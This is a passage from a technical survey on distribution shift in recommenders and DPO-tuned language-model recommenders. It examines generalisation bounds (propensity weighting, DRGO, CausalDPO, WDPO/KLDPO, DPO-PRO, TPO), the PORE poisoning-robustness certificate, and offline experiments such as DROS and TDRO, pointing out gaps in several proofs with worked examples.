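| Method | Uses random ratings | Yahoo! R3 error | Yahoo! R3 NDCG@5 | Coat error | Coat NDCG@5 |
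|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No | 1.734 | 0.765 | 1.217 | 0.662 |
| Weighted, propensities from the log | No | 1.732 | 0.765 | 1.204 | 0.672 |
| Weighted, propensities from random ratings | Yes | 1.128 | 0.745 | 1.068 | 0.677 |
| DAMF | No | 1.279 | 0.790 | 1.137 | 0.685 |

Weighting barely improved on the unweighted model when propensities were estimated from the log alone, even though the table shows the best of four estimators. Without using random ratings, DAMF closed most of the gap in error on Yahoo! R3. Better rating predictions did not always give better rankings. On Yahoo! R3, the weighted model that used random ratings had both the lowest error and the lowest NDCG@5 in the table. The theorem covers only the error, and Saito and Nomura leave a ranking bound to future work.

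In the training plots, the first two terms of the bound fall together with the true loss, but the full bound is much larger. Saito gives the complexity as proportional to $a\sqrt{(\text{users}+\text{items})/M}$, where $a$ limits the size of the predicted ratings. Yahoo! R3 has 15,400 users, 1,000 songs and about 300,000 ratings. With squared error on a five-star scale, $L$ is 8. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the complexity term is about $18.7a$. The largest possible squared error is 16, so the bound is vacuous for any $a$ of 1 or more. DAMF's results are evidence that reducing the discrepancy helps, but they do not come with a useful guarantee.

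### Exposure that depends on something unrecorded

Propensity weighting also assumes that, given the recorded features, whether a pair enters the log is unrelated to the user's preference. An unobserved confounder, a hidden cause of both, breaks this assumption. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (Xiao, Chen and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a user's finances, which affect feedback but which most systems cannot measure.

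Suppose the shop displays an expensive tent only to the richest fifth of campers and does not record income. Of those who see it, 80% buy it, but only 30% of all campers would if they saw it. Without income in the data, every camper appears to have a propensity of 0.2. Every record therefore gets a weight of 5, and the weighted purchase rate stays at 80%.

Xiao and colleagues add a term for this error. Let $k$ be the probability of a positive response among exposed pairs with given features, and $g$ the probability among all pairs with those features. Let $\kappa$ be the weight on the biased log, with the remaining $1-\kappa$ on data from random exposure, if there are any. Leaving out the finite-data terms, the bound is

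$$R_Q(f)\le\kappa\hat R_P(f)+(1-\kappa)\hat R_Q(f)+\kappa\Big[\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\min\big(\mathbb{E}_P|g-k|,\ \mathbb{E}_Q|g-k|\big)\Big].$$

For campers and the tent, $|g-k|$ is 0.5. Random data help because setting $\kappa=0.5$ halves the weight of both shift terms in the bound. However, this also adds a finite-data term for the random sample, and these samples are usually small because random recommendations annoy users.

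Like Saito and Nomura's bound, this one has no $\lambda$ and so holds only if the candidates include the true preference function. A second version avoids that condition by replacing $\frac12 d$ with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)/2}$. The new term stays finite even if the shop never displayed some pairs, because $Q$ covers all pairs. For the shop, the KL divergence is $\ln 2$, so the term is 0.59, slightly more than the total variation distance of 0.5.

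Without random exposure, nobody can compute $|g-k|$. Xiao and colleagues try to reduce it through self-training, in which the model labels unexposed pairs with its own predictions and then trains on those labels. They report that this brings the two relations closer in practice. Self-training cannot correct the error in the tent example, because a model that has learned the 80% rate will assign it to every camper.

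### What the bounds come to when computed

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 published bounds. None of the original papers computed its whole bound, although some computed parts, generally for simpler models than neural networks. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, usually some form of $\lambda$. Many also define the divergence as a maximum over all candidate models. For a neural network, a search for that maximum may stop too early and give a value too low to use in an upper bound.

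Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds under favourable conditions. They assumed an unchanged relation between input and outcome, which no statistical test can confirm. They also assumed overlap, meaning that every target input has a positive probability in the source. To handle neural networks, they used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a randomly drawn model. Let $G_0$ be a distribution over models chosen before seeing the evaluation data, and $G$ the distribution after training. Their importance-weighted bound is

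$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim G}R_Q(f)\le\frac1c\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim G}\hat R_P^{\,w}(f)+B\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(G\|G_0)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2c(1-c)\,n}.$$

$\hat R_P^{\,w}$ is the weighted source error, $B$ is the largest weight, and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. $B$ multiplies the finite-data term, so limited data matters more when the shift is larger.

The first task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the two domains mixed plain images and images with coloured backgrounds in different proportions. The second was to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding, using 246,072 source images and 89,696 target images from two collections. $B$ was about 11 in both tasks. All four bounds were above 1, so they were vacuous.

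To tighten the bound, Breitholtz and Johansson used a data-dependent prior. They trained a network on part of the source data for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and centred the prior, $G_0$, on the result. They then continued training on all the source data to get $G$, and evaluated the bound on the data that had not influenced $G_0$. This kept $G$ close to $G_0$, which makes the bound smaller. Suppose $n=10{,}000$, $B=11$, $c=0.5$, the confidence is 95% and the weighted error is 0.05. Reducing the KL divergence between $G$ and $G_0$ from 1,000 to 10 then lowers the bound from 2.3 to 0.13.

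With these priors, some of the bounds fell below 1 on both tasks. The tightest bound needed target labels for one of its terms. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest that used only observable data. It was not precise enough to decide when to stop training, because it reached its minimum at a different time from the target error. It tended to be lower for network designs that performed better, so it might help in choosing between models.

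These results depend on overlap and exact weights. Breitholtz and Johansson built overlap into both tasks and took the weights as known, but a recommender's operator usually has neither. In the same numerical example, raising $B$ from 11 to 100 increases the bound from 0.13 to 0.36. The assumption of an unchanged relation also fails for a language-model recommender whenever item popularity or exposure changes.

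Where overlap fails, one of the four bounds adds a term equal to the share of target cases outside the source's support times the highest error any candidate could have on them. The Yahoo! R3 log has ratings for 1.8% of all user-item pairs. If a system that shows each item with a probability of 0 or 1 had produced a log that sparse, the other 98.2% of pairs would lie outside the support, and this term alone could reach 0.98.

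## Bounds stated for recommenders and preference-tuned language models

Breitholtz and Johansson took their bounds from general theory and computed them on images. Other papers state bounds for recommenders, or for DPO, which many language-model recommenders use in training. To judge such a bound, we need to know which risk it limits and for which future distributions, whether an operator can measure its terms, whether training reduces the shift term, and whether anyone has computed its value.

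### A graph recommender

A graph recommender treats users and items as points and purchases as links between them. It describes each point by a list of numbers that depends on the point's neighbours. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, present one called DRGO. It cleans these lists with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, and then sorts the users into clusters. Training gives more weight to clusters with high losses, within an ambiguity set based on the Sinkhorn distance, a Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term that smooths it. For losses of at most $B$, the theorem reads

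$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathfrak{R}_n+B\,W(P,Q)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\hat R$ is DRGO's training objective, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is a Rademacher complexity. The main part of the objective is the ranking loss $-\ln\sigma(s^+-s^-)$, where $s^+$ is the score of an item the user chose and $s^-$ is the score of an item the user did not choose.

One of the proof's two gaps is that it caps the ranking loss at $\ln2\approx0.69$, which is correct only if the chosen item scores at least as high as the other. If the chosen item scores 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05. Limiting all scores to between −5 and 5 would give a valid but much looser cap of about 10.

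The proof also adds the Wasserstein term without deriving it, and the term is wrong in general. Suppose the designer puts the stove and the kettle at distance 0.1, the model's loss is 0 on the stove and $B$ on the kettle, and all demand moves from the stove to the kettle. The risk rises by $B$, but the term allows for a rise of only $0.1B$. As in the bound of Li and colleagues, a correct term would multiply the distance by the fastest rate at which the loss can change, which is $10B$ here.

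Even a corrected bound would be hard to use, because $W(P,Q)$ depends on future users. DRGO builds $P$, its nominal distribution, from the 10% of users and items that appear on the largest number of shortest paths through the graph, on the assumption that they influence the rest. Training uses no data from $Q$, so there is no way to check during training whether this choice brings $P$ closer to $Q$. The radius of 0.05 came from comparing recommendation results on two datasets, not from measuring a shift. Zhao and colleagues add that the bound is tight only if $Q$ is a mix of the training groups, which excludes new kinds of user, and they give no value for the bound.

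An entropy term in the objective also affects which mixes of users get protection. If we ignore the radius, each cluster's worst-case weight is proportional to $e^{\hat R_i/\beta}$, where $\hat R_i$ is the cluster's loss and $\beta$ is the strength of the entropy term. This is the KL weighting rule, except that it starts from equal weights instead of the clusters' shares of the log. With losses of 0.2 for mainstream users and 0.6 for niche users and $\beta=0.3$, niche users get 79% of the weight even if they make up only 10% of the log.

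### Does DPO amplify the environment?

Much of the same team developed CausalDPO, the method for language-model recommenders that Zhao and colleagues published in 2026. Their first result concerns ordinary DPO. They claim that it amplifies links between purchases and the environment, such as a promotion. The proof assumes that the log-probability of an item $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=w_E\,f_E(y,E)+w_{\text{rest}}\,f_{\text{rest}}(y,X_{\text{rest}})+b.$$

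$E$ is the environment, $X_{\text{rest}}$ is the rest of the prompt, $f_E$ measures how well the item fits the environment, and $w_E$ is the weight the model puts on that fit. According to the proof, every training step raises $w_E$ if chosen items fit the environment better on average than rejected ones. The proof then assumes that the size of the step is constant, so $w_E$ grows in proportion to the number of steps.

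The step size varies, however. DPO multiplies each pair's contribution by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin by which the model favours the chosen item relative to its reference copy. This factor is smaller for pairs the model gets right than for pairs it gets wrong. Suppose that during the promotion, customers with the same history buy the novel 60% of the time and the atlas 40%. Once the model's margin in favour of the novel reaches $\ln1.5\approx0.41$, the contributions from the two kinds of pair cancel and the weight stops rising.

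The amplification is still real, but the proof does not explain why. After SFT, the reference copy already gives the novel 1.5 times the atlas's probability. DPO then fits the same 60:40 split on top of the reference. If the rejected items are drawn uniformly at random, the ratio becomes $1.5\times1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ in DPO | Novel's probability relative to the atlas's | Novel's share of the two |
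|---|---|---|
| No DPO (SFT only) | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.84 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 86 | 99% |

This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' observation that DPO led the model to recommend popular items more often and unpopular ones less often. The best value of $\beta$ in their tests was 2, where the effect is mild. But the calculation applies equally to stable preferences. If 60% of these customers have a stable preference for the novel, DPO exaggerates that too. The proposition therefore does not show that DPO favours unstable features over stable ones.

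The second half of the proposition bounds the resulting error:

$$\text{error}\le2C\,|w_E|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(E\mid x),\,Q(E\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$C$ is the largest absolute value of $f_E$, and TV is the total variation distance. If the promotion applied to 80% of the training cases with a given history and will apply to 30% of future ones, TV is 0.5. With $C=1$ and $w_E=0.4$, the bound is 0.4. It limits the average change in the environment's contribution to a log-probability, not the change in loss or hit rate.

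The proof of the bound assumes that customers with the same history choose the same items in training and in use, at least approximately. For a language-model recommender, a change in item popularity breaks this assumption. The proof also makes $E$ part of the prompt $x$, so $x$ determines $E$. Both distributions then put all their probability on the same value, the distance between them is zero, and the bound implies no error under any shift. If $E$ is hidden instead, the formula for $\log\pi_\theta$ describes a model that uses information missing from its prompt.

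Nobody can determine $w_E$ by inspecting a real language model's parameters, and Zhao and colleagues report no value for any term. CausalDPO's training could in principle lower $w_E$, but it cannot change how often promotions will occur.

### A bound over environments

CausalDPO clusters the examples in each training batch into inferred environments and adds a penalty for differences between them. Its second result uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. It is the largest difference in average value that any function from a restricted class can show between the two distributions. A kernel $k(e,e')$, which measures the similarity of two environments, defines the class and its norm $\|g\|_k$:

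$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\max_{\|g\|_k\le1}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\,g(e)-\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,g(e)\Big|.$$

The squared MMD between $P$ and $Q$ equals the average similarity within $P$ plus the average similarity within $Q$ minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose the similarity is 1 for the same season and 0 for different seasons. If 90% of the training environments are summers and 10% are winters, and future environments are split evenly between the two, the MMD is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx0.57$.

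Let $P_E$ be the distribution that produced the training environments and $Q_E$ the distribution of future ones. The proposition's statement takes a maximum over training environments, but the proof compares average risks. With $n$ training environments, a loss of at most $B$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q_E}R_e-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nR_{e_i}\Big|\le2\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+L\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P_E,Q_E).$$

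$L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's score. The second term is large in practice because $n$ counts environments, not purchases. With $B=1$, five environments and 95% confidence, it is $\sqrt{2\ln40/5}\approx1.21$, so the bound is vacuous even before we add the other two terms. Reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 740 environments, which is more than 60 years of logs for a shop that treats each month as an environment.

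The theorem also assumes that the environments are independent draws from $P_E$. CausalDPO obtains its environments by clustering one batch of examples with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. The number of clusters depends on the batch and the algorithm's settings. Setting DBSCAN to find more clusters would increase $n$ without adding information about future conditions.

A further mismatch concerns the shift term. The bound contains the discrepancy between training environments and future ones. The training penalty is

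$$\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(p_m,p_{m'}),$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution of the model's outputs in inferred training environment $m$. This compares training environments with each other. It also compares outputs, while the bound compares the environments themselves, and no adjustment to the model can change those. Suppose a log covers two Decembers equally and training brings the penalty to zero. If next December is unlike either of them, the similarity kernel above gives $\mathrm{MMD}(P_E,Q_E)=\sqrt{0.25+0.25+1}\approx1.22$. With $L=1$, that term alone is vacuous too.

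The appendix proof does not establish the shift term either. It assumes that the score, as a function of the environment, has a norm of at most $C$, and shows that similar environments then have similar risks. But the final line gives the term as $L\cdot\mathrm{MMD}$, dropping $C$. For example, let $P_E$ be uniform over 100 promotions and $Q_E$ uniform over 100 new ones, with a loss of 0 in the old promotions and 1 in the new ones. The MMD is 0.14, but the risk rises by 1. The loss as a function of the promotion has a norm of 10 here, so including the missing constant would have corrected the bound. The proof also allows the loss to depend directly on the environment, for instance because people's choices change, but it bounds only the effect of changes in the model's score.

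A repaired theorem could explain how such a penalty might help. The difference in risk is at most the norm of the function $e\mapsto R_e$ times $\mathrm{MMD}(P_E,Q_E)$, if that norm is finite. Making $R_e$ nearly constant across environments could make this bound smaller. However, the penalty is computed only on the inferred training environments, and equal risk there does not limit the risk in a new one.

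Between these two results, Zhao and colleagues state that minimising their objective gives a policy that is invariant and able to separate chosen from rejected items. They argue that a large enough $\lambda$ brings the gradient of the penalty to zero, and that the output distributions are then equal. But a zero gradient shows only that small changes to the model would not reduce the penalty, which may still be large.

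Equal output distributions may not be desirable. One output the paper suggests comparing is the probability the model gives to the chosen item. If that probability has the same distribution in every cluster, the average log loss is also the same in every cluster. REx imposes the same condition, so both methods penalise a correct model when some customers are harder to predict than others.

### Robust versions of DPO

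Researchers who work on general language models have combined DPO with DRO more directly. Most of their theorems assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of answer $a$ to prompt $s$ is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta\cdot\psi(s,a')}}.$$

The features $\psi$ are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. When DPO compares two answers, the sums in the denominators cancel, so training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the answers' features. A recommender that ranks a fixed catalogue using frozen item descriptions could meet the assumption of fixed features, but one that adjusts all the parameters of a language model to generate titles does not.

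Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, define WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein set, and KLDPO, which uses a KL set. Both sets cover the joint distribution of prompts, answers and preferences. Let $\theta_n$ be the robust solution from $n$ pairs and $\theta^*$ the robust solution from unlimited data. For WDPO, with features of length at most 1, weights of length at most $b$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

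$$\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^2\le\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\ln(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2n}},\qquad K=\ln(1+e^{4\beta b}),\quad\gamma=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta b}}{(1+e^{4\beta b})^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures coverage, or how much the paired answers differ along every direction of the feature space. It must be positive for every distribution in the ambiguity set, which limits the set's radius. For example, a KL set that contains a distribution of only camping pairs is too large, because that distribution doesn't cover features that matter only for books.

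The theorem bounds the distance between the parameters WDPO learns from a finite log and those of the best robust model. It doesn't bound the loss among future users, for whom WDPO has only the guarantee that every DRO method has. With 64 features, $\lambda$ can be at most $4/64$. With $\beta=b=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 2, the largest possible distance between two allowed weight vectors, only after about 24 million pairs. With fewer pairs, it gives no information about how close the learned parameters are. For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The robust bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four.

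KLDPO has the same rate, with an extra factor that is exponential in the largest loss divided by a constant. The theorem gives no value for that constant, so nobody can calculate the bound.

Xu and colleagues run approximate algorithms. WDPO adds a penalty on how fast the loss changes with the input, which matches the Wasserstein problem only when the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. At such radii, DRO mainly protects against overfitting. KLDPO weights each pair by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ at a fixed temperature, so its actual radius changes during training.

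In one test, models trained on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text were evaluated as the preferences moved towards angry text. Standard DPO's performance deteriorated, while that of both robust versions stayed stable. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO with $\tau=0.005$ raised the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24 but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.34.

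Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a total variation set and aim at changes in the prompts. Their theorem for DPO, again with log-linear policies, concerns optimisation. After a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the expected worst-case loss is within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. The required batch size is, up to a logarithmic factor, proportional to

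$$\frac{\beta^2(2b+J)^2(1+2\rho)^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad J=\max\left|\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right|.$$

$J$ could be large for a recommender whose rejected items are chosen at random. If the reference model gives the chosen title a probability of 0.1 and a random title a probability of 0.000001, then $J$ is at least 11.5. With $b=1$, the batch must then be about 20 times as large as it would be for $J=1$.

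Within a batch, the worst-case distribution moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. In a batch of 64 with $\rho=0.2$, that pair gets about 22% of the weight, 14 times its normal share. If it records an accidental click, the click strongly influences the update.

Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data, and tested it on held-out data from that collection and on two other datasets.

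| Radius $\rho$ | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best radius differs between the two outside datasets, and the largest radius lowers the score on HHH Alignment by almost 5 points. Scores on the training source rise with the radius, although robust training should sacrifice some average performance there. Part of the gain may therefore come from an effect on optimisation or overfitting rather than from protection against shift.

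### Uncertain preferences and separate radii

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that sets over the whole joint distribution guard against implausible prompts and answers. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps both fixed and varies only the preference. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that people prefer the first of two answers. The true probability $p$ may be any value with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$. The worst $p$ is the one furthest from what the model believes, so the robust loss has a closed form. When the model favours the first answer by a margin $m$, it is

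$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\min\big\{q,\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}\,m.$$

This formula holds for any policy, including a full language model. Kim and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to their robust problem and that training can follow its exact gradient. These results mean the method needs little compute, but they give no bound on the loss among future users beyond what follows from the definition of the set.

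If the permitted range for $p$ includes 0.5, the robust loss is lowest at $m=0$, where the model's preference matches its reference copy's. With $\rho=0.05$ and $q=0.6$, the range is 0.49 to 0.71. DPO-PRO would therefore leave the novel at 60% in the promotion example, while standard DPO with $\beta=1$ raises it to 69%.

However, the method needs the value $q=0.6$ as an input. A purchase log normally records a single choice for each pair, which gives $q=1$. The permitted range then shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$, but then every pair gets the same uncertainty and the method no longer distinguishes weak preferences from clear ones.

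*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses separate radii for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for a given prompt and pair of answers. The preference radius allows a share of the labels to flip even where the log records only one choice, so it works with ordinary purchase data. The distribution of answer pairs for a given prompt stays fixed.

Their theorem also assumes a log-linear policy and coverage in every feature direction. It bounds the distance between the parameters learned from a finite log and those learned from unlimited data. The bound shrinks as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group, but one of its terms contains a constant with no stated value. Even without that term, at the earlier settings of 64 features and $\beta=b=1$, with two groups and no label flips, the smallest group needs about 29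 million pairs before the bound drops below 2. The theorem also fixes a penalty for moving prompts rather than a limit on how far they may move, so the prompt radius affects the solution only through the group weights.

To use any of these methods, a recommender's operator has to supply information that a log does not usually contain.

| Method | Changes in the set | What the operator must supply |
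|---|---|---|
| WDPO | Small moves of histories, items or choices | A distance between cases, a radius, and coverage under every distribution in the set |
| KLDPO | New weights for logged pairs | A temperature, and the same coverage |
| Total variation DPO | New weights for logged pairs | A radius, and a limit on the reference model's probability ratios |
| DPO-PRO | The preference between two given items | A preference probability for each pair, for example from repeated choices |
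| TPO | Group mix, histories and preferences | Group labels, two radii per group and one for the mix, and enough pairs in every group |

A change in exposure or a new item changes which pairs occur. TPO and DPO-PRO exclude that change by design, and uncertainty sets that only reweight logged pairs cannot represent it. WDPO can move a logged pair to one that includes a new item, such as the kettle, but only if the designer has placed that item near another item.

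### A certificate that an operator can compute

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different kind of guarantee, against data poisoning, in which an attacker creates fake users whose ratings distort what real users see. A recommender is $(e,r)$-provably robust for a user if at least $r$ items from a given set remain among that user's top $N$ recommendations after an attacker adds up to $e$ fake users. The fake users may rate any number of items in any way, and the attacker may know the algorithm and all the genuine ratings.

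PORE achieves this by voting. It draws many random samples of $s$ users each, trains a separate recommender on each sample using any conventional algorithm, and recommends the items that these recommenders choose most often. If fake users are few, most samples contain none of them, and the recommenders trained on those samples make the same recommendations as before the attack.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the certificate comes from. Suppose a shop has 1,000 genuine customers and trains each recommender on a random sample of ten users. If an attacker adds ten fake users, each sample has about a 90% chance of containing only genuine customers. In the worst case, every recommender with a fake user in its sample drops one item and promotes another. Among recommenders whose sample includes Ana, an item is certain to stay ahead of a rival if its share of the votes was more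 than 9.4 percentage points higher than the rival's before the attack. The required lead is 0.9 points with one fake user and about 55 points with 50.

Suppose each recommender picks three items for Ana, and the vote shares are 80% for the stove, 70% for the tent, 65% for the atlas, 45% for the kettle and 40% for the novel. The shop displays the top two. With one fake user, the stove and the tent are certain to stay, so $r=2$. With ten fake users, the atlas could overtake the tent but not the stove, so $r=1$. With 50, this argument gives no guarantee for either item. Jia and colleagues find $r$ for each user by solving an optimisation problem. They cannot train on every possible sample, so they train a limited number of recommenders and use upper and lower limits on the vote shares.

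Every quantity in this certificate comes from the log or the operator's settings, except the number of fake users, which is assumed. Jia and colleagues evaluated the certificate on three MovieLens datasets of film ratings. If the given set consists of the films a user went on to like, at least $r$ of the $N$ recommendations are correct under any such attack, so the share of correct recommendations is at least $r/N$.

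The certificate does not extend to ordinary distribution shift, because it assumes that every genuine user's record stays the same. It would cover the arrival of ten new customers, since the theorem does not require the added users to be fake. But a change of season alters the behaviour of most existing customers, and adding users cannot represent that. Stable recommendations can even be harmful under drift, because a guarantee that Ana will still see the stove after she gives up camping guarantees a bad recommendation.

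## Offline experiments on conventional recommenders

Operators can rarely compute the bounds above, so the evidence for robust recommenders comes mainly from experiments. In an offline experiment, researchers split a public dataset into training and test sets with different distributions, then compare how well several methods rank the test items. Many report Recall@K, the share of a user's test items ranked in the top K. When each user has only one test item, Recall@K equals HR@K.

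### How researchers build a shift

| Design | Construction | What it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling by popularity | The test set has about equally many interactions with every item, while a few popular items dominate the training set | A service in which popularity no longer affects what people find | Items that gain or lose popularity, and every other kind of change |
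| Splitting by time | Early interactions for training, late ones for testing | Normal use of a recommender | The cause of any loss, since all kinds of shift occur together |
| Random or full exposure | Users respond to random items, or to every item in a small catalogue | Demand for items that the system did not display | Changes over time, and how people behave when they choose for themselves |

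Resampling the test set to make item popularity uniform also skews the training data further towards popular items. For DRGO, the graph recommender with a Sinkhorn ambiguity set, Zhao and colleagues hold out 20% of the interactions as such a test set. Suppose a shop has sold five items 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 times. A uniform test set of 20 purchases takes four of each, which leaves 46, 16, 11, 6 and 1 for training. The best seller was 10 times as common as the rarest item and is now 46 times as common, and the model has to learn about the rarest item from a single purchase.

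The direction of this shift is also known in advance. If only the items' shares change, the best ranking orders items by the probability that the user chooses each one, divided by that item's share of the training data. Suppose Ana's next purchase has a 40% chance of being a tent and a 10% chance of being a kettle, while tents make up 50% of training purchases and kettles 5%. The ratios are 0.8 and 2, so the kettle should come first. An engineer can add this correction to an ordinary recommender without an ambiguity set or an invariance penalty, but the popularity experiments described below do not use it as a baseline.

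A time split either cuts the whole log at a single date or holds out each user's latest interactions as the test set. With the second method, one user's test period can come before another user's training period. If Ana stopped shopping in March and Ben continued until July, the model can train on purchases Ben made after March and then be tested on Ana's March purchases. Its training data then includes information about which items became popular after the purchases it has to predict.

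For exposure, researchers use the random ratings in Yahoo! R3 and Coat, or KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. KuaiRec includes a small table with every user's response to every video. Scores on this table are not comparable with scores on an ordinary test set. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the same graph recommender had an NDCG@20 of 0.021 on ordinary KuaiRec data and 0.427 on the small table. This is probably because each user has many relevant videos in the small table, so even a mediocre ranking puts some of them near the top.

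### DRO when demand changes over time

In *A Generic Learning Framework for Sequential Recommendation with Distribution Shifts*, Yang, He and colleagues add a robust term to the ordinary loss of recommenders that predict the next item in a sequence. Their method, DROS, takes item frequencies in the training log, smoothed by an exponent, as the nominal distribution and puts a KL ambiguity set around it. The loss inside the robust term is the squared difference between the model's score for an item and its target, which is 1 if the item was chosen and 0 if it was not. As with the softmax loss, the engineer sets a temperature instead of a radius.

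Yang and colleagues sorted three datasets by time and used the first 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. They added DROS to three models, each with three standard losses, and HR@20 and NDCG@20 rose in every case. With GRU4Rec, a recurrent neural network, and a binary classification loss, HR@20 on KuaiRec rose from 3.3% to 4.4%. Each figure is an average of five runs, which varied by much less than this gain.

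However, the theorem behind DROS does not explain the result. It requires the future distribution to lie within the radius that the temperature implies. For losses between 0 and 1, a temperature $\tau$ gives a KL radius of at most $1/(8\tau^2)$. Yang and colleagues searched temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 when tuning DROS for the main comparison, so the radius would be at most 0.5. They also divided YooChoose, a log of online purchases, into four successive periods. The item distributions of the later periods had a KL divergence of between 3 and 5 from the first. If the losses stayed between 0 and 1, the later periods were far outside the ambiguity set. DROS still beat ordinary training when it learned from the first period and predicted the others, with relative gains of 21% to 53% across two models and two datasets.

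Some of the gain may come from a better loss function. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the softmax loss, which is equivalent to DRO over the unchosen items. For SASRec, an attention-based model, HR@20 on YooChoose was 3.7% with the yes-or-no loss, 4.5% with the softmax version and 4.9% with DROS. Switching to the softmax loss therefore achieved almost two thirds of the improvement seen with DROS.

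In two further tests, the accuracy of DROS depended strongly on its settings. Accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues reversed the nominal distribution, so that rare items had the highest probability. It also collapsed when they lowered the temperature far enough, because the ambiguity set then includes distributions unlike real user behaviour. At very high temperatures, the results approached those of ordinary training.

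Lin, Wang and colleagues, in *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation*, study new items, which a recommender has to judge by features such as their pictures. They argue that group DRO can protect the wrong items, because the group with the highest loss in the log may be one that is going out of fashion. Their method, TDRO, clusters items by their features and divides the log into periods. Its ambiguity set contains mixtures of the item groups, as in group DRO, but it chooses the group to emphasise by the score

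$$(1-\lambda)\hat R_j+\lambda\,g_j\cdot\sum_e e^{pe}g^e.$$

$\hat R_j$ is the loss on group $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of that loss. $g^e$ is the sum of the groups' gradients in period $e$, $p$ controls how much more the recent periods count, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The second term is large if a training step on group $j$ would also reduce the loss in recent periods. Suppose books have a loss of 0.6 and a second term of 0.2, while camping gear has 0.5 for both. Group DRO would emphasise books, but with $\lambda=0.5$ the TDRO score is 0.40 for books and 0.50 for camping gear, so TDRO would emphasise camping gear.

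Lin and colleagues added TDRO to CLCRec, a recommender that learns to match items' features with users' past choices.

| Recall@20 | All items | Known items | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon clothing: CLCRec | 1.06% | 2.00% | 1.35% |
| With group DRO | 1.21% | 2.37% | 1.44% |
| With TDRO | 1.30% | 2.37% | 1.66% |
| Micro-video: CLCRec | 5.83% | 11.35% | 6.23% |
| With group DRO | 6.56% | 11.73% | 7.19% |
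| With TDRO | 7.03% | 11.80% | 7.61% |

When Lin and colleagues removed the trend term, recall on new items in the Micro-video data fell from 7.61% to 6.22%, about the same as for CLCRec alone. On Amazon it fell only from 1.66% to 1.60%. They also divided Amazon users into three groups by how much their items' features shifted between training and testing. Recall rose only from 0.24% to 0.27% in the group with the largest shift, and from 2.18% to 2.54% in the group with the smallest.

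Kwai, the third dataset, has no common timeline, so Lin and colleagues split it at random. TDRO improved recall over all items there too, from 7.4% to 8.4% in the main results and to 8.1% in a later table. Group DRO lowered recall to 6.6%. A random split does not create a shift over time, so TDRO's gain must have another cause.

### DRO when exposure is the problem

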